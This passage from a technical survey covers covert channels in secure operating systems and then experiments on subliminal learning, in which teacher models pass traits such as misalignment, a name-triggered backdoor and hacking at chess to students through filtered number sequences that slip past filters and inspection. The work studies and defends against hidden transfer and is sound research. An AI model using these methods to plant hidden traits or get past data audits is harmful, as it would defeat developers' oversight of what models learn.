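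The upper threshold of 100 bits per second also became outdated. By 1999, Millen found it hard to think of that rate as high, because programs could signal at thousands of bits per second by competing for the memory bus. He considered such channels nearly unavoidable.

### Closing channels by dividing resources

Static allocation closes the channels that work by using up a shared resource, but how much it slows the system depends on the resource. Dividing memory into fixed shares can slow a system considerably, but the National Computer Security Center reported that designers could divide up the names Unix System V gives to the objects programs use to exchange messages with no significant loss of speed.

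Designers can't give each program its own part of a bus, but they can have programs take turns using it. In a computer with several processors, the operating system can run programs simultaneously only if they share a security level. These programs may still slow one another down, but the delays no longer pass information to a lower level. Little processing capacity is lost if most of the programs waiting to run share a level, but if each has a different level, all the processors but one stand idle. Administrators might therefore want to turn this mode on only when the threat justifies it.

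Designers can also remove the feature that causes a channel. For the billing channel Lampson described, the National Computer Security Center suggested that a system stop charging users individually and give everyone the same fixed limits on computing time, or produce one bill for each security level. It expected little trouble from either change. But designers had to keep other features, such as Unix's refusal to delete a directory that isn't empty, because too many programs rely on them.

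### Noise and delays

Many systems number their programs consecutively as they start, which creates a channel of 10 to 500 bits per second. The receiver starts two programs and compares their numbers. The sender signals 1 by starting a program in between, which leaves a gap in the numbers, and 0 by starting nothing. Designers can reduce this channel to almost nothing by having the system pick unused numbers at random. This takes hardly any time, because no legitimate program relies on consecutive numbers. It works less well when there are few numbers to choose from.

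Designers can also run extra programs, called spurious processes, to create the kind of interference a busy machine would cause in a channel. This cuts the channel's capacity by up to about 75%, so a leak takes at most about four times as long. The inode channel would still carry about 12 bits per second, and the extra programs slow down everyone else's work.

Delays can be better targeted. Many storage channels work by exhausting a resource, so one of the two signals is an error message. Such errors are rare in normal use, so if the system waits before reporting them, honest users hardly notice, while a program using the channel has to wait constantly. This doesn't work for the program numbers, because every program gets one when it starts and a delay would slow them all.

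The sender can partly avoid the delay by using the slow signal less often. Suppose the designers of Secure Xenix had added two seconds to every failed attempt to open a file. If the sender used 0s and 1s equally, the inode channel would carry about 1 bit per second, just within the Orange Book's guideline. But applying Millen's method to the new times gives about 2.5 bits per second, because the best code consists mostly of fast 0s. Reducing the capacity to 1 bit per second would take a delay of more than six seconds.

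Deciding where in the operating system to put a delay is also hard. The National Computer Security Center traced one variable in Unix, a flag on files, and listed nine paths to it through five operations. Designers can delay each operation separately by just as much as it needs, but this takes a lot of code, and it isn't always possible to determine within an operation which channel an error belongs to. They can instead put the delay in the few internal functions that all the paths share. The delay then has to be long enough for the fastest operation, so the slower ones wait longer than necessary. Millen described a much cruder solution that someone had built, a setting that adds a chosen number of milliseconds to every request a program makes to the operating system.

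### Fuzzy time

Delays and random numbers deal with one channel at a time. Fuzzy time is a set of techniques that weaken many timing channels at once by reducing the accuracy of every clock a program can use. Wei-Ming Hu of Digital Equipment Corporation developed it for the VAX security kernel because of fast timing channels in the hardware. The company designed the kernel for A1, the highest Orange Book rating.

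The kernel's clock ticks at random intervals, about 20 milliseconds apart on average. Between ticks, the kernel holds back everything that could reveal the time, such as signals from disks, and delivers it all at the next tick. A program can therefore no longer measure a delay of a few microseconds on the bus. The National Computer Security Center estimated that the method reduced the VAX system's performance by 5 to 6%, and considered it practical even where speed matters a lot.

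Trostle (1993), in *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System*, predicted that a spy could still send roughly 50 bits per second under fuzzy time. With ticks 20 milliseconds apart, that is about one bit per tick, and fifty times the Orange Book's acceptable rate. The prediction comes from a mathematical model, not a measurement, and Trostle suggested several remedies, including a redesign of the scheduler. Fuzzy time also depends on controlling every clock. Vattikonda, Das and Shacham (2011), in *Eliminating Fine Grained Timers in Xen*, considered it for cloud computing, but it wasn't clear that it would work on ordinary x86 processors, which let programs read a counter of clock cycles.

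### The Pump

The most carefully analyzed design came from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, Kang and Moskowitz (1993) dealt with the timing channel in their payroll example, in which a high program acknowledges a low program's message. If the high program can choose whether each acknowledgment takes 1 or 2 milliseconds, the number of different messages $N(k)$ that it can send in $k$ milliseconds is

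$$N(k) = N(k-1) + N(k-2)$$

These are the Fibonacci numbers, which grow by a factor of about 1.618 at each step, so the capacity is $\log_2 1.618 \approx 0.69$ bits per millisecond, or almost 700 bits per second. If longer delays are allowed too, the capacity approaches 1,000 bits per second.

The Pump is a trusted device between the two programs. It works in four steps:

1. The low program sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer.
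2. The Pump waits for a random time and sends the low program an acknowledgment.
3. The high program takes the message from the buffer when it is ready, and acknowledges it to the Pump.
4. The Pump deletes the message and notes how long the high program took.

This keeps delivery reliable. An acknowledgment means the Pump has the message and will deliver it, so the low program can delete its own copy. If the buffer is on a disk and the messages are numbered, no messages are lost in a crash. If the low program never gets an acknowledgment, it sends the message again, and the Pump uses the number to recognize and discard any duplicate.

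The length of the random wait is the crucial choice. If the Pump acknowledges messages faster than the high program takes them, the buffer fills up. The low program then has to wait until the high program makes room, and the high program can signal as if the Pump weren't there. If the Pump is too slow, the buffer runs empty and both programs wait for no reason. Kang and Moskowitz therefore matched the low program's average wait to the high program's average response time over its last $m$ messages. If $\bar H$ is this average, $O$ the fixed time needed to handle a message, $\phi$ the probability that the buffer is full and $\bar s$ the average wait for space, the random delay should have the mean

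$$\bar A = \bar H - O - \phi \bar s$$

The delay followed an exponential distribution, which has no maximum. If the delay had a maximum, the high program could withhold its response for longer than that, and the low program could reliably identify the extra wait as a signal.

The high program can still influence the average, but only slowly. To send one fairly clear signal, it might respond quickly $m$ times, so that the Pump speeds up, and then stop long enough for the buffer to fill. This takes at least $2m + 1$ times its shortest response time. With responses of 1 millisecond and an average over 1,000 messages, one signal takes about two seconds. The Pump therefore also helps protect the short secrets that concerned Moskowitz and Kang.

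Their estimate of the worst case is that the Pump cuts the capacity from $1/O$ to

$$\frac{1}{nO}$$

where $n$ is the number of messages the buffer can hold, provided that $m$ is at least as large. With an overhead of 1 millisecond, a buffer for 100 messages would reduce 1,000 bits per second to 10, and reaching the Orange Book's 1 bit per second would take a buffer for 1,000. This is not a complete proof. They examined three ways for the high program to signal. For one of them, in which it changes only the average and never fills the buffer, they said that a full analysis would be quite complicated, and gave reasons for expecting the same limit.

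The Pump hardly slows communication while nobody abuses it, because the low program waits on average about as long as the high program needs anyway. *A Case Study of Two NRL Pump Prototypes* (Kang, Moskowitz and colleagues, 1996) reports that the basic design performs as well as an ordinary unprotected buffer. By then the laboratory had two working prototypes, one on a commercial system with a B3 rating and one on a simple PC running DOS. Its researchers also extended the Pump to networks with many senders and receivers, and supported that design with simulations. *The Pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, 2005) reviews more than ten years of work, including difficulties with manufacturing and certifying the device.

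### Why logs often miss covert use

Auditing leaves a channel open and relies on the fear of discovery to deter its use. The Orange Book required that a system be able to audit storage channels but didn't require anyone to do so, which weakens the deterrent. The National Computer Security Center also found that it was often impossible to tell from the logs of the time whether someone had used a channel.

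The logs recorded which program requested which operation on which object, and whether it succeeded. They didn't record the shared variable behind the channel, such as the number of free slots in the inode table. An entry showing that a file was opened successfully could come from a sender filling the table, a receiver testing it, or an ordinary user. An error message is sometimes more informative, because it may point to one variable. But many operations affect several variables, and users can exploit this by spreading a message over several channels so that each one seems to carry a constant string of 0s or 1s.

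Researchers proposed logging the variables too, and described how to do this for Secure Xenix. Even with a complete log, an administrator can't tell what leaked, because the sender can encrypt it first, and encrypted data look like noise. But an administrator who knows that a channel was used can estimate how fast it ran. Some timing channels, such as those that use a shared bus, are impractical even to detect, because they work below the level at which the system keeps logs.

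These weaknesses make it hard to know how often anyone used covert channels in practice. Millen reports that the question of whether anyone had went unanswered for years because it was so sensitive, until Bob Morris, a former chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center, answered only "Yes" at a workshop.

### Systems whose operations engineers could list

The channel rates and slowdowns are specific to particular machines. Fuzzy time slowed a VAX by 5 to 6%, and nobody could assume the same for another computer. But engineers could repeat the work on a new system, because they could list its operations and time each one. The National Computer Security Center expected them to measure a channel again after narrowing it, since an estimate made in advance doesn't show that a delay works as intended.

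For an AI model, engineers can narrow a channel and measure what remains only in the surrounding software, for example by giving the model's files random names. In Unix, they could delay all nine paths to a variable because they had found them all, but nobody can list the paths by which a teacher model's trait affects its choice of words. Separate experiments are needed to test measures that disturb those choices, such as having another model reword the answers.

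For training, the Pump also restricts the wrong direction. It protects secrets, so it narrows only the channel from the high program back to the low one and delivers every message from low to high unchanged. A developer who trains a student on an untrusted teacher's answers has to worry about the answers themselves, which the Pump would deliver.

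## Experiments on what passes from teacher to student

Researchers test what a teacher's answers pass on by giving the teacher a trait, having it write about something else, training a student on the text and checking whether the student has picked up the trait. Most of this work follows a design that Cloud, Le and colleagues introduced in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*.

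### Owls in lists of numbers

In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and asked it to write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". A filter removed every answer that broke a strict format, so only numbers and punctuation remained. They then fine-tuned a student, the original model without the instruction, on these numbers and asked it in many different wordings what its favorite animal was. The student chose owls much more often than it had before fine-tuning. A second student, trained on numbers that the original model had written without any such instruction, did not, so fine-tuning on numbers alone doesn't explain the change.

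*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The original model named the cat as its favorite animal in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers did so in 2.9%, and a student of the cat-loving teacher in 91.1%.

Cloud and colleagues found the same effect for several animals and trees, and with computer code and mathematical reasoning in place of numbers. How the teacher got its trait also made little difference. They said in an online discussion that teachers fine-tuned to love an animal passed on the preference too.

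The most worrying trait tested was misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or malicious answers. The misaligned teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In one version of the experiment, the teacher generated numbers, and those with bad associations, such as 666, were removed. In another, it wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and only examples with correct answers and harmless reasoning were kept. The students became misaligned in both versions, but students trained on reasoning from aligned teachers did not. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the list of traits to skills and backdoors.

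A filter might have missed some references to the trait. To check, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, showed a model many examples at once to see whether it could pick out the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Some transfers failed. Cloud and colleagues could not pass on a tendency to seek wealth. According to Nief and colleagues, the original experiments on Qwen worked only for the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix. Most failures came from pairing different base models. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, changed students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen. Traits also did not pass between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, although all three split text into the same tokens. They did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained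 both from the same earlier model.

These comparisons establish interference in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, but they don't show how strong the effect is in ordinary distillation, where data rarely come from a single teacher instructed to love owls.

### Recognizing digits after training on noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a much simpler network, which recognizes handwritten digits from a standard collection called MNIST. Kitkana and Arora (2026) describe the setup in detail in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has 13 outputs. Ten give the scores for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three mean nothing. Training the teacher to recognize digits uses only the first ten outputs, but it also changes the other three because all 13 depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same random weights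 as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of pure noise.

The student never sees a digit or a digit score, yet over 100 runs it recognized 55% of digits on average, where guessing would get 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. In Li and colleagues' version, the student reached 75%, but only 9.5% if it had started from different random weights. When they froze everything except the shared inner layers, the student still reached 73%, but it stayed at the level of guessing when only the layer that produces the meaningless outputs could change.

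In this experiment the student sees exact output values, whereas a student of a language model usually sees only sampled tokens. But the experiment shows that the effect doesn't depend on an association between owls and numbers in human writing, because noise has no meaning.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights from which both models start, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is the small change that gave it the trait. Write $f(\theta)$ for all the outputs of a model with weights $\theta$ on the training inputs, and $J$ for the table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when each weight changes, measured at $\theta_0$. For a small $d$, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by

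$$f(\theta_0 + d) - f(\theta_0) \approx Jd$$

Suppose the student learns by reducing half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. One step of gradient descent, with step size $\eta$, changes its weights by

$$\Delta = \eta \, J^T J d$$

To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, take the inner product of the two changes, which is positive when they point in broadly the same direction:

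$$d \cdot \Delta = \eta \, d^T J^T J d = \eta \, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small step on some loss $L$, then $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L$, and imitation changes the student's value of $L$ by about $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\lVert Jd \rVert^2$. For example, $L$ might be lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". Imitating the teacher on numbers will then raise the probability the student assigns to that sentence, or at least not lower it.

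A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Suppose the number it writes depends on $a + b$, and its preference for owls depends on $a$ alone. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises $a$ by 0.1, which also raises its number by 0.1. The student is trained only on the number, which doesn't show which weight changed, so gradient descent raises both by 0.05. The student now matches the teacher's number and has gained half as much preference for owls. A student with a different starting point might write numbers that depend on $b - a$ instead. Raising its number by 0.1 then raises $b$ by 0.05 and lowers $a$ by 0.05, which weakens its preference for owls.

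Cloud and colleagues acknowledged several limits of the theorem. It assumes that teacher and student each take a single small step, that the student sees the teacher's logits rather than sampled tokens, and that nobody filters the data. It also allows the movement towards the teacher to be zero. One reader objected that training on unrelated outputs might be expected to move the student almost at right angles to the trait, which the theorem doesn't exclude. One author replied that ruling out movement in the wrong direction is still informative, and that the proof gives a formula for the size of the effect. But he also admitted that he would not have predicted the experimental results from the theorem alone.

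Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over many steps. In the digit experiment, the student's updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. The average cosine between the update and the direction that improves digit recognition was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. When they removed the part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. This slight but persistent alignment therefore caused nearly all of the student's digit learning in this small network.

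### How far a base model resembles a key

The failures across base models make the starting weights look like a cryptographic key. A person reading the file sees only numbers, but training on the same file changes one student's favorite animal and not another's, depending on each student's starting weights.

The comparison with a key is misleading in other ways. A key has to be secret, but anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Qwen. An inspector with the same base model can therefore train a student on the data and look for changes, as the researchers did. The holder of a key can also read a message without being changed by it, whereas a model with the right weights did not find the trait by reading the numbers and had to be trained on them.

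A good cipher can carry any message, and a nearly correct key is as useless as a wrong one. Teachers, however, can pass on only some traits, and related base models can share part of the effect. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, notes from an MIT lecture, Syla and Li (2026) warn against taking the comparison with ciphers literally and describe this kind of training as bringing out tendencies the student already had.

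### Entangled tokens

The theorem doesn't explain why numbers in particular should affect a language model's preference for owls. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its internal representation has only thousands of dimensions, so it can't adjust every token independently. If "owl" is entangled with "087", a teacher that loves owls will write "087" more often, and a student that learns to do the same will become more likely to write "owl".

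One experiment tested the effect of entangled numbers using prompts instead of training. When Qwen2.5-7B was told that it loved the number 23, the share of answers naming the cat as its favorite animal rose from 1% to 90%. This kind of prompt worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning worked for 7. The entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in the data from most of the corresponding teachers.

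The researchers' own defense suggests that entanglement is only part of the explanation. Entangled numbers tend to be improbable, so they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so much of the transfer remained.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) questions what the prompts measure, since "entanglement" can mean several things. For example, it can mean that the probabilities of an animal and a number rise together, or that the fixed vectors the model uses to score them point in similar directions. Evidence for one doesn't establish the other. Qwen also splits nearly all numbers into single digits, so "087" is three tokens and can't be entangled with "owl" in the simple way the theory describes.

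*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* tests this more directly. Students trained on number sequences with the preferred token hidden gave that token a probability of 1.7%, about 110 times the original figure. The preference disappeared when the experimenters removed the overlap between the token's output vector and those of related number tokens, but not when they removed a random set of directions. The paper nevertheless concludes that entanglement is not the main cause in this setting.

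### Divergence tokens and fragile transfer

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) looked for the tokens in the data that matter. They compared teachers with different favorite animals and marked the tokens where the teachers' outputs would have differed, which they called divergence tokens. These were few, because most of a number sequence would be the same whatever the teacher's favorite animal. When they excluded divergence tokens from the student's training, the effect disappeared, according to Nief and colleagues. It persisted when they excluded entangled tokens instead, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026).

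This agrees with information theory, since a token that every teacher would have written carries no information about which teacher wrote it. It shows where the signal is but not how a few digits make the student fond of cats.

Schrodi and colleagues also found that transfer is easy to disrupt. When they shuffled the numbers among a teacher's answers, which kept the same numbers but changed their order and the questions they followed, students of Qwen and Gemma teachers picked up much less. Cloud and colleagues had seen the same effect with GPT-4.1 nano.

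Nief and colleagues found more ways in which transfer breaks down. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. If $W$ is a table of original weights, LoRA replaces it with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin tables of new numbers, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the rank $r$ determines how complicated the addition can be. Transfer was weak at low ranks, strongest somewhere in the middle and weak again at high ranks. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and dolphins never worked. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect vanished.

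The effect also depended on the prompt. Qwen normally runs with a short introductory instruction that states its name and maker. One student was trained with this instruction on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. It mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instruction was present and in 13% when it was absent, not far above the original model's 9%. Switching off LoRA's addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for cats and eagles.

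Researchers have produced subliminal learning while training all the weights, so the earlier conclusion by Nief and colleagues that it is an artifact of LoRA is too strong. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (Feng, 2026) attributes the apparent effect of rank largely to the learning rate and the amount of data. High ranks need many more different number sequences, and repeating the same 10,000 doesn't help because it adds no new divergence tokens. The dependence on prompts is harder to dismiss. A trait that appears only after a particular instruction is less likely to reach users, but it is also easier to miss in a test that leaves the instruction out.

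### Small correlations that add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in how models assign probabilities. Let $s$ be an instruction, $p$ a question and $r$ an answer. They assume that each instruction has a vector $\phi(s)$ and each pair of question and answer a vector $\psi(p,r)$, such that

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

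Earlier measurements had shown that vectors of about 10,000 dimensions capture much of the pattern. The effect of an instruction on the probability of an answer is then

$$\log P(r \mid s, p) - \log P(r \mid p) \approx (\phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)) \cdot \psi(p, r)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no instruction. If this is positive, the answer points slightly in the direction of the instruction, even if it contains nothing but numbers. Fine-tuning on many such answers moves the model in the sum of their directions, so it ends up behaving as if it had received the instruction.

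Averaged over the teacher's own answers, the left-hand side is the relative entropy, Cachin's measure, between the teacher's distributions with and without the instruction. It is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if the instruction makes no difference to the numbers. As far as the assumption holds, any difference in what the teacher writes pushes the student towards the trait on average.

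Aden-Ali and colleagues tested the idea without letting any teacher write the data. They took an ordinary collection of preference data, in which each question has a better answer $r^+$ and a worse one $r^-$, and scored every pair by how much an instruction would strengthen the preference:

$$\left[\log \frac{P(r^+ \mid s,p)}{P(r^- \mid s,p)}\right] - \left[\log \frac{P(r^+ \mid p)}{P(r^- \mid p)}\right]$$

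The researchers removed examples that were openly related to the instruction and trained a student on the highest-scoring examples that remained. When the instruction was to answer in Spanish, the selected examples were all in English, but the student began to answer in Spanish. The method also gave students a favorite animal and the persona of an evil ruler.

The selected data worked on students from other model families, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes as a difference from classical subliminal learning. The theory predicts some transfer of this kind because it assumes that the vectors $\psi$ are roughly the same in every model. That assumption makes it hard to explain Cloud and colleagues' failures to get transfer across base models, unless models happen to differ on number sequences. Feng also found that transfer grew with LoRA's rank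 when using selected preference data, which is another difference between the two settings.

### Steering vectors

Blank and colleagues looked inside the models. While a network processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can often change a model's behavior by adding one fixed list, a steering vector, to its activations. Blank and colleagues calculated how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher's activations on average:

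$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \left[ h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) \right]$$

where $h(s,x)$ stands for the activations on prompt $x$ after instruction $s$. They calculated $v_{\text{student}}$ in the same way, from the activations before and after the student's training. During training, the student's vector came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's.

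They then tested whether these vectors cause the effect:

- When they removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations but kept the instruction, the resulting numbers passed on almost nothing.
- When they gave the teacher no instruction and added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ instead, the numbers passed on the trait.
- When they set the student's component along $v_{\text{student}}$ back to its original value, more than half of the trait disappeared.
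- When they added $v_{\text{student}}$ to an untrained model, that model showed the trait.

The theory also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues measured how strongly a steering vector could make Qwen prefer each of 16 animals. Subliminal learning tended to work better for animals with stronger steering effects (a rank correlation of 0.75). Both steering and subliminal learning failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. A student also copied a random vector from its teacher, but the vector had no meaning, so the student didn't acquire a recognizable trait.

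They attribute the failures across models to differences in how models represent concepts. A vector that means "cat" makes a teacher talk about cats, which a filter catches, but it also shifts the teacher's choice of numbers in a way specific to that model. Only a student that represents concepts the same way can recover the vector from that shift. In a test on OLMo, an open American model, adding OLMo's own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers of a Qwen teacher with that trait.

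Blank and colleagues don't claim that steering vectors explain everything, and some findings contradict theirs. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, students imitated the steering vector when their teacher was steered, but not when it was given an instruction, which is the usual setup. Blank and colleagues also found that transfer required an adaptive optimizer, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Others have achieved transfer with plain gradient descent, though Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce one of those results and couldn't.

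Some of the disagreement may come from treating these explanations as rivals. A trait could shift the teacher's activations along a vector, show up at a few divergence tokens and be stronger where tokens are entangled. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found all three in Qwen2.5-7B, using teachers biased towards one letter in multiple-choice questions. Excluding divergence tokens cut the transferred bias to a quarter, entanglement predicted which letters transferred best, and the experimenters could control the bias through a direction in the activations. But the eight models tested showed five different patterns. Phi-3-medium had a clear internal representation of the bias but didn't choose the letter more often. An explanation that holds for Qwen, the model in most of these experiments, may therefore not hold for other models.

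### Tracing transfer through pretraining

Comparing commercial models can't show which shared feature matters, because models of different origin differ in every feature at once. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied one feature at a time, using small open models released in several versions. In the Pythia family, two models can share their starting weights but see the training data in a different order, or start from different weights and see the data in the same order. In the OLMo family, the training text itself can also differ.

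For each pair, Tang and colleagues trained many students with different settings and counted those that gave a higher probability to the teacher's favorite animal than any control student did. The last column shows the median rise, in percentage points, among those students only.

| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|---|
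| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia, two sizes | Not the starting weights | 18% | 1.9 |
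| Pythia and OLMo | Neither architecture nor starting weights | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was much stronger within one model, but it exceeded chance in every row. So Cloud and colleagues' statement that the effect occurs only between models with the same base is not true in general. The theorem still holds, because it shows that a shared starting point is sufficient under its assumptions, not that it is necessary. In OLMo, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights, which suggests that models can develop similar internal layouts by learning from the same documents.

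The sizes of these effects may not carry over to large chat models. Tang and colleagues mostly used a Pythia model with 160 million weights, and their strongest results across Pythia models often required training so long that it damaged the student's language ability, though OLMo students showed little of this damage. Draganov and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support, having passed preferences between model families through filtered ordinary text.

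When the student learned from the teacher's logits instead of sampled numbers, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. In these experiments the student wrote the text, as in DeepSeek's method, and the teacher supplied probabilities for each token. A preference for an animal passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer was probably not subliminal, because a teacher that loves bears gives words for them higher probabilities even when the text never mentions bears, and the student sees those probabilities. When Tang and colleagues let students learn only from each teacher's ten most probable tokens and left out animal names, transfer dropped sharply. Almost none remained when the teacher was the Pythia model with 160 million weights and the student was the one with 410 million.

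They also disagree with earlier work about what carries the trait in number sequences. The shuffling experiments of Cloud and of Schrodi had seemed to show that frequencies matter little. To test this, they counted how often a biased teacher's answers began with each number, then drew random numbers with the same frequencies, so that neither order nor context could carry the trait. These artificial sequences kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. How much frequencies matter evidently depends on the model, so a developer can't assume that shuffling a teacher's numbers will remove a trait.

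Finally, Tang and colleagues separated the ability to pass on a preference from the ability to acquire one. They saved 13 versions of a model from different points in its pretraining and tried every version as teacher and as student. Some versions were good teachers and poor students, or the other way round. In Pythia, a factor for the teacher multiplied by a factor for the student, with a correction for how close the two versions were, accounted for 95 to 98% of the variation in transfer. A version that fails to pass a trait to a copy of itself may therefore be a good teacher but a poor student. Its data could still change another student, which a developer would discover only by testing that student.

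## Experiments on how much influence passes

Experiments with favorite animals show that a trait can pass from teacher to student, but they show little about how much can pass, because naming one of 16 animals takes only four bits. An experiment can measure capacity if we treat the teacher's trait as the signal sent, one training run as one use of the channel, and the student's behavior in tests as the signal received. Several experiments from 2026 used larger signals or compared ways of training the student.

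### A random network, a backdoor and cheating at chess

Dubiński and colleagues, in *Beyond Owls*, wanted to pass on a skill that the student model couldn't already have. They made a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others. They then fine-tuned a Qwen model on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs. This model, the teacher, wrote 250,000 continuations of word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary requests. The researchers removed all texts that contained digits or words from the task, and trained a student with the same base model on the rest.

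The experimenters scored the predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the outputs that a prediction explains. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the prediction is no better than always guessing the average. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens scored 0.38, even though the experimenters had removed digits and number words from those tokens too. A student that learned from the sampled text scored 0.00.

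The same researchers tested three other traits. The first was counting letters in a list of words, which the base model could already do, though badly. The second was a backdoor, a behavior that appears only after a trigger. In this case, the teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. The third was cheating at chess against a computer opponent that the model can beat only by hacking, for example by overwriting the board position.

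| Trait | Training data | Student learned from | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the random network ($R^2$) | 260,000 texts without digits | Logits | 0.27 (best linear formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| The same | The same | Sampled tokens | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | Sampled tokens | 27.3% (base model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
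| French after a woman's name | 90,000 number sequences | Logits | 0.0% (men's names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Hacking at chess | 100,000 number sequences | Logits | 10.9% (base model) | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The result for the random network is the best of three. With two other random networks, the students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly worse than the best linear formula for each network. These students had clearly learned something, since the base model gave an answer in the right format only 0.1% of the time. But they had mostly learned the simpler part of the pattern.

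If the network's outputs were normally distributed, a prediction with a given $R^2$ would carry at least

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \log_2 (1 - R^2)$$

bits about each output. That is about 0.34 bits for the student and 1.8 for the teacher. Nobody can multiply these figures by the number of test questions to find out how much passed during training, because all the answers depend on the same 420 parameters.

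Something did pass through the sampled text despite the score of 0.00. The student trained on it gave four numbers in the right format every time, so it had learned the form of the answers without their content. More text might also have raised the score. In the backdoor experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained another student on sampled tokens alone, using 4.5 million number sequences, 50 times as many as before. It first answered in French after about 3.4 million sequences, and reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. This student had a different teacher and different training settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but it does show that withholding logits can slow a channel without closing it.

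The students in the main backdoor experiment also answered in French 20.2% of the time after women's names that the teacher had never seen in training, so they had learned something more general than a list of names. The strength of the effect ranged from 15.0% to 38.8% among three students, each with its own teacher. When the experimenters applied LoRA to all the main layers instead of only the attention layers, which relate words to one another, the rate never exceeded 1%. They acknowledge that restricting LoRA to the attention layers is not standard practice, and describe their results as proof that complex traits can pass, not as an estimate of how often they do.

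The chess result can be expressed in bits. Students of teachers that had not learned to cheat hacked in at most 7.3% of games. If an observer receives a student that is equally likely to have had a cheating or an ordinary teacher, and the hacking rates are 58.3% and 7.3% respectively, watching one game gives about 0.23 bits of information about the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues used 64 games for each student. Over that many games, a cheating teacher's student would hack in about 37 and an ordinary teacher's student in about 5. The observer would then be almost certain which kind of teacher the student had, so the training run would have carried nearly one full bit about the teacher.

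### More than a short instruction

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether an instruction or a steering vector could reproduce everything the students learned. If one could, the channel might have done little more than select a behavior the model already had. Their best instruction for counting letters raised accuracy from 27.3% to only 29.8%, half of what the best student achieved. For the random network, even an instruction with 128 worked examples left the model doing worse than if it had always given the average.

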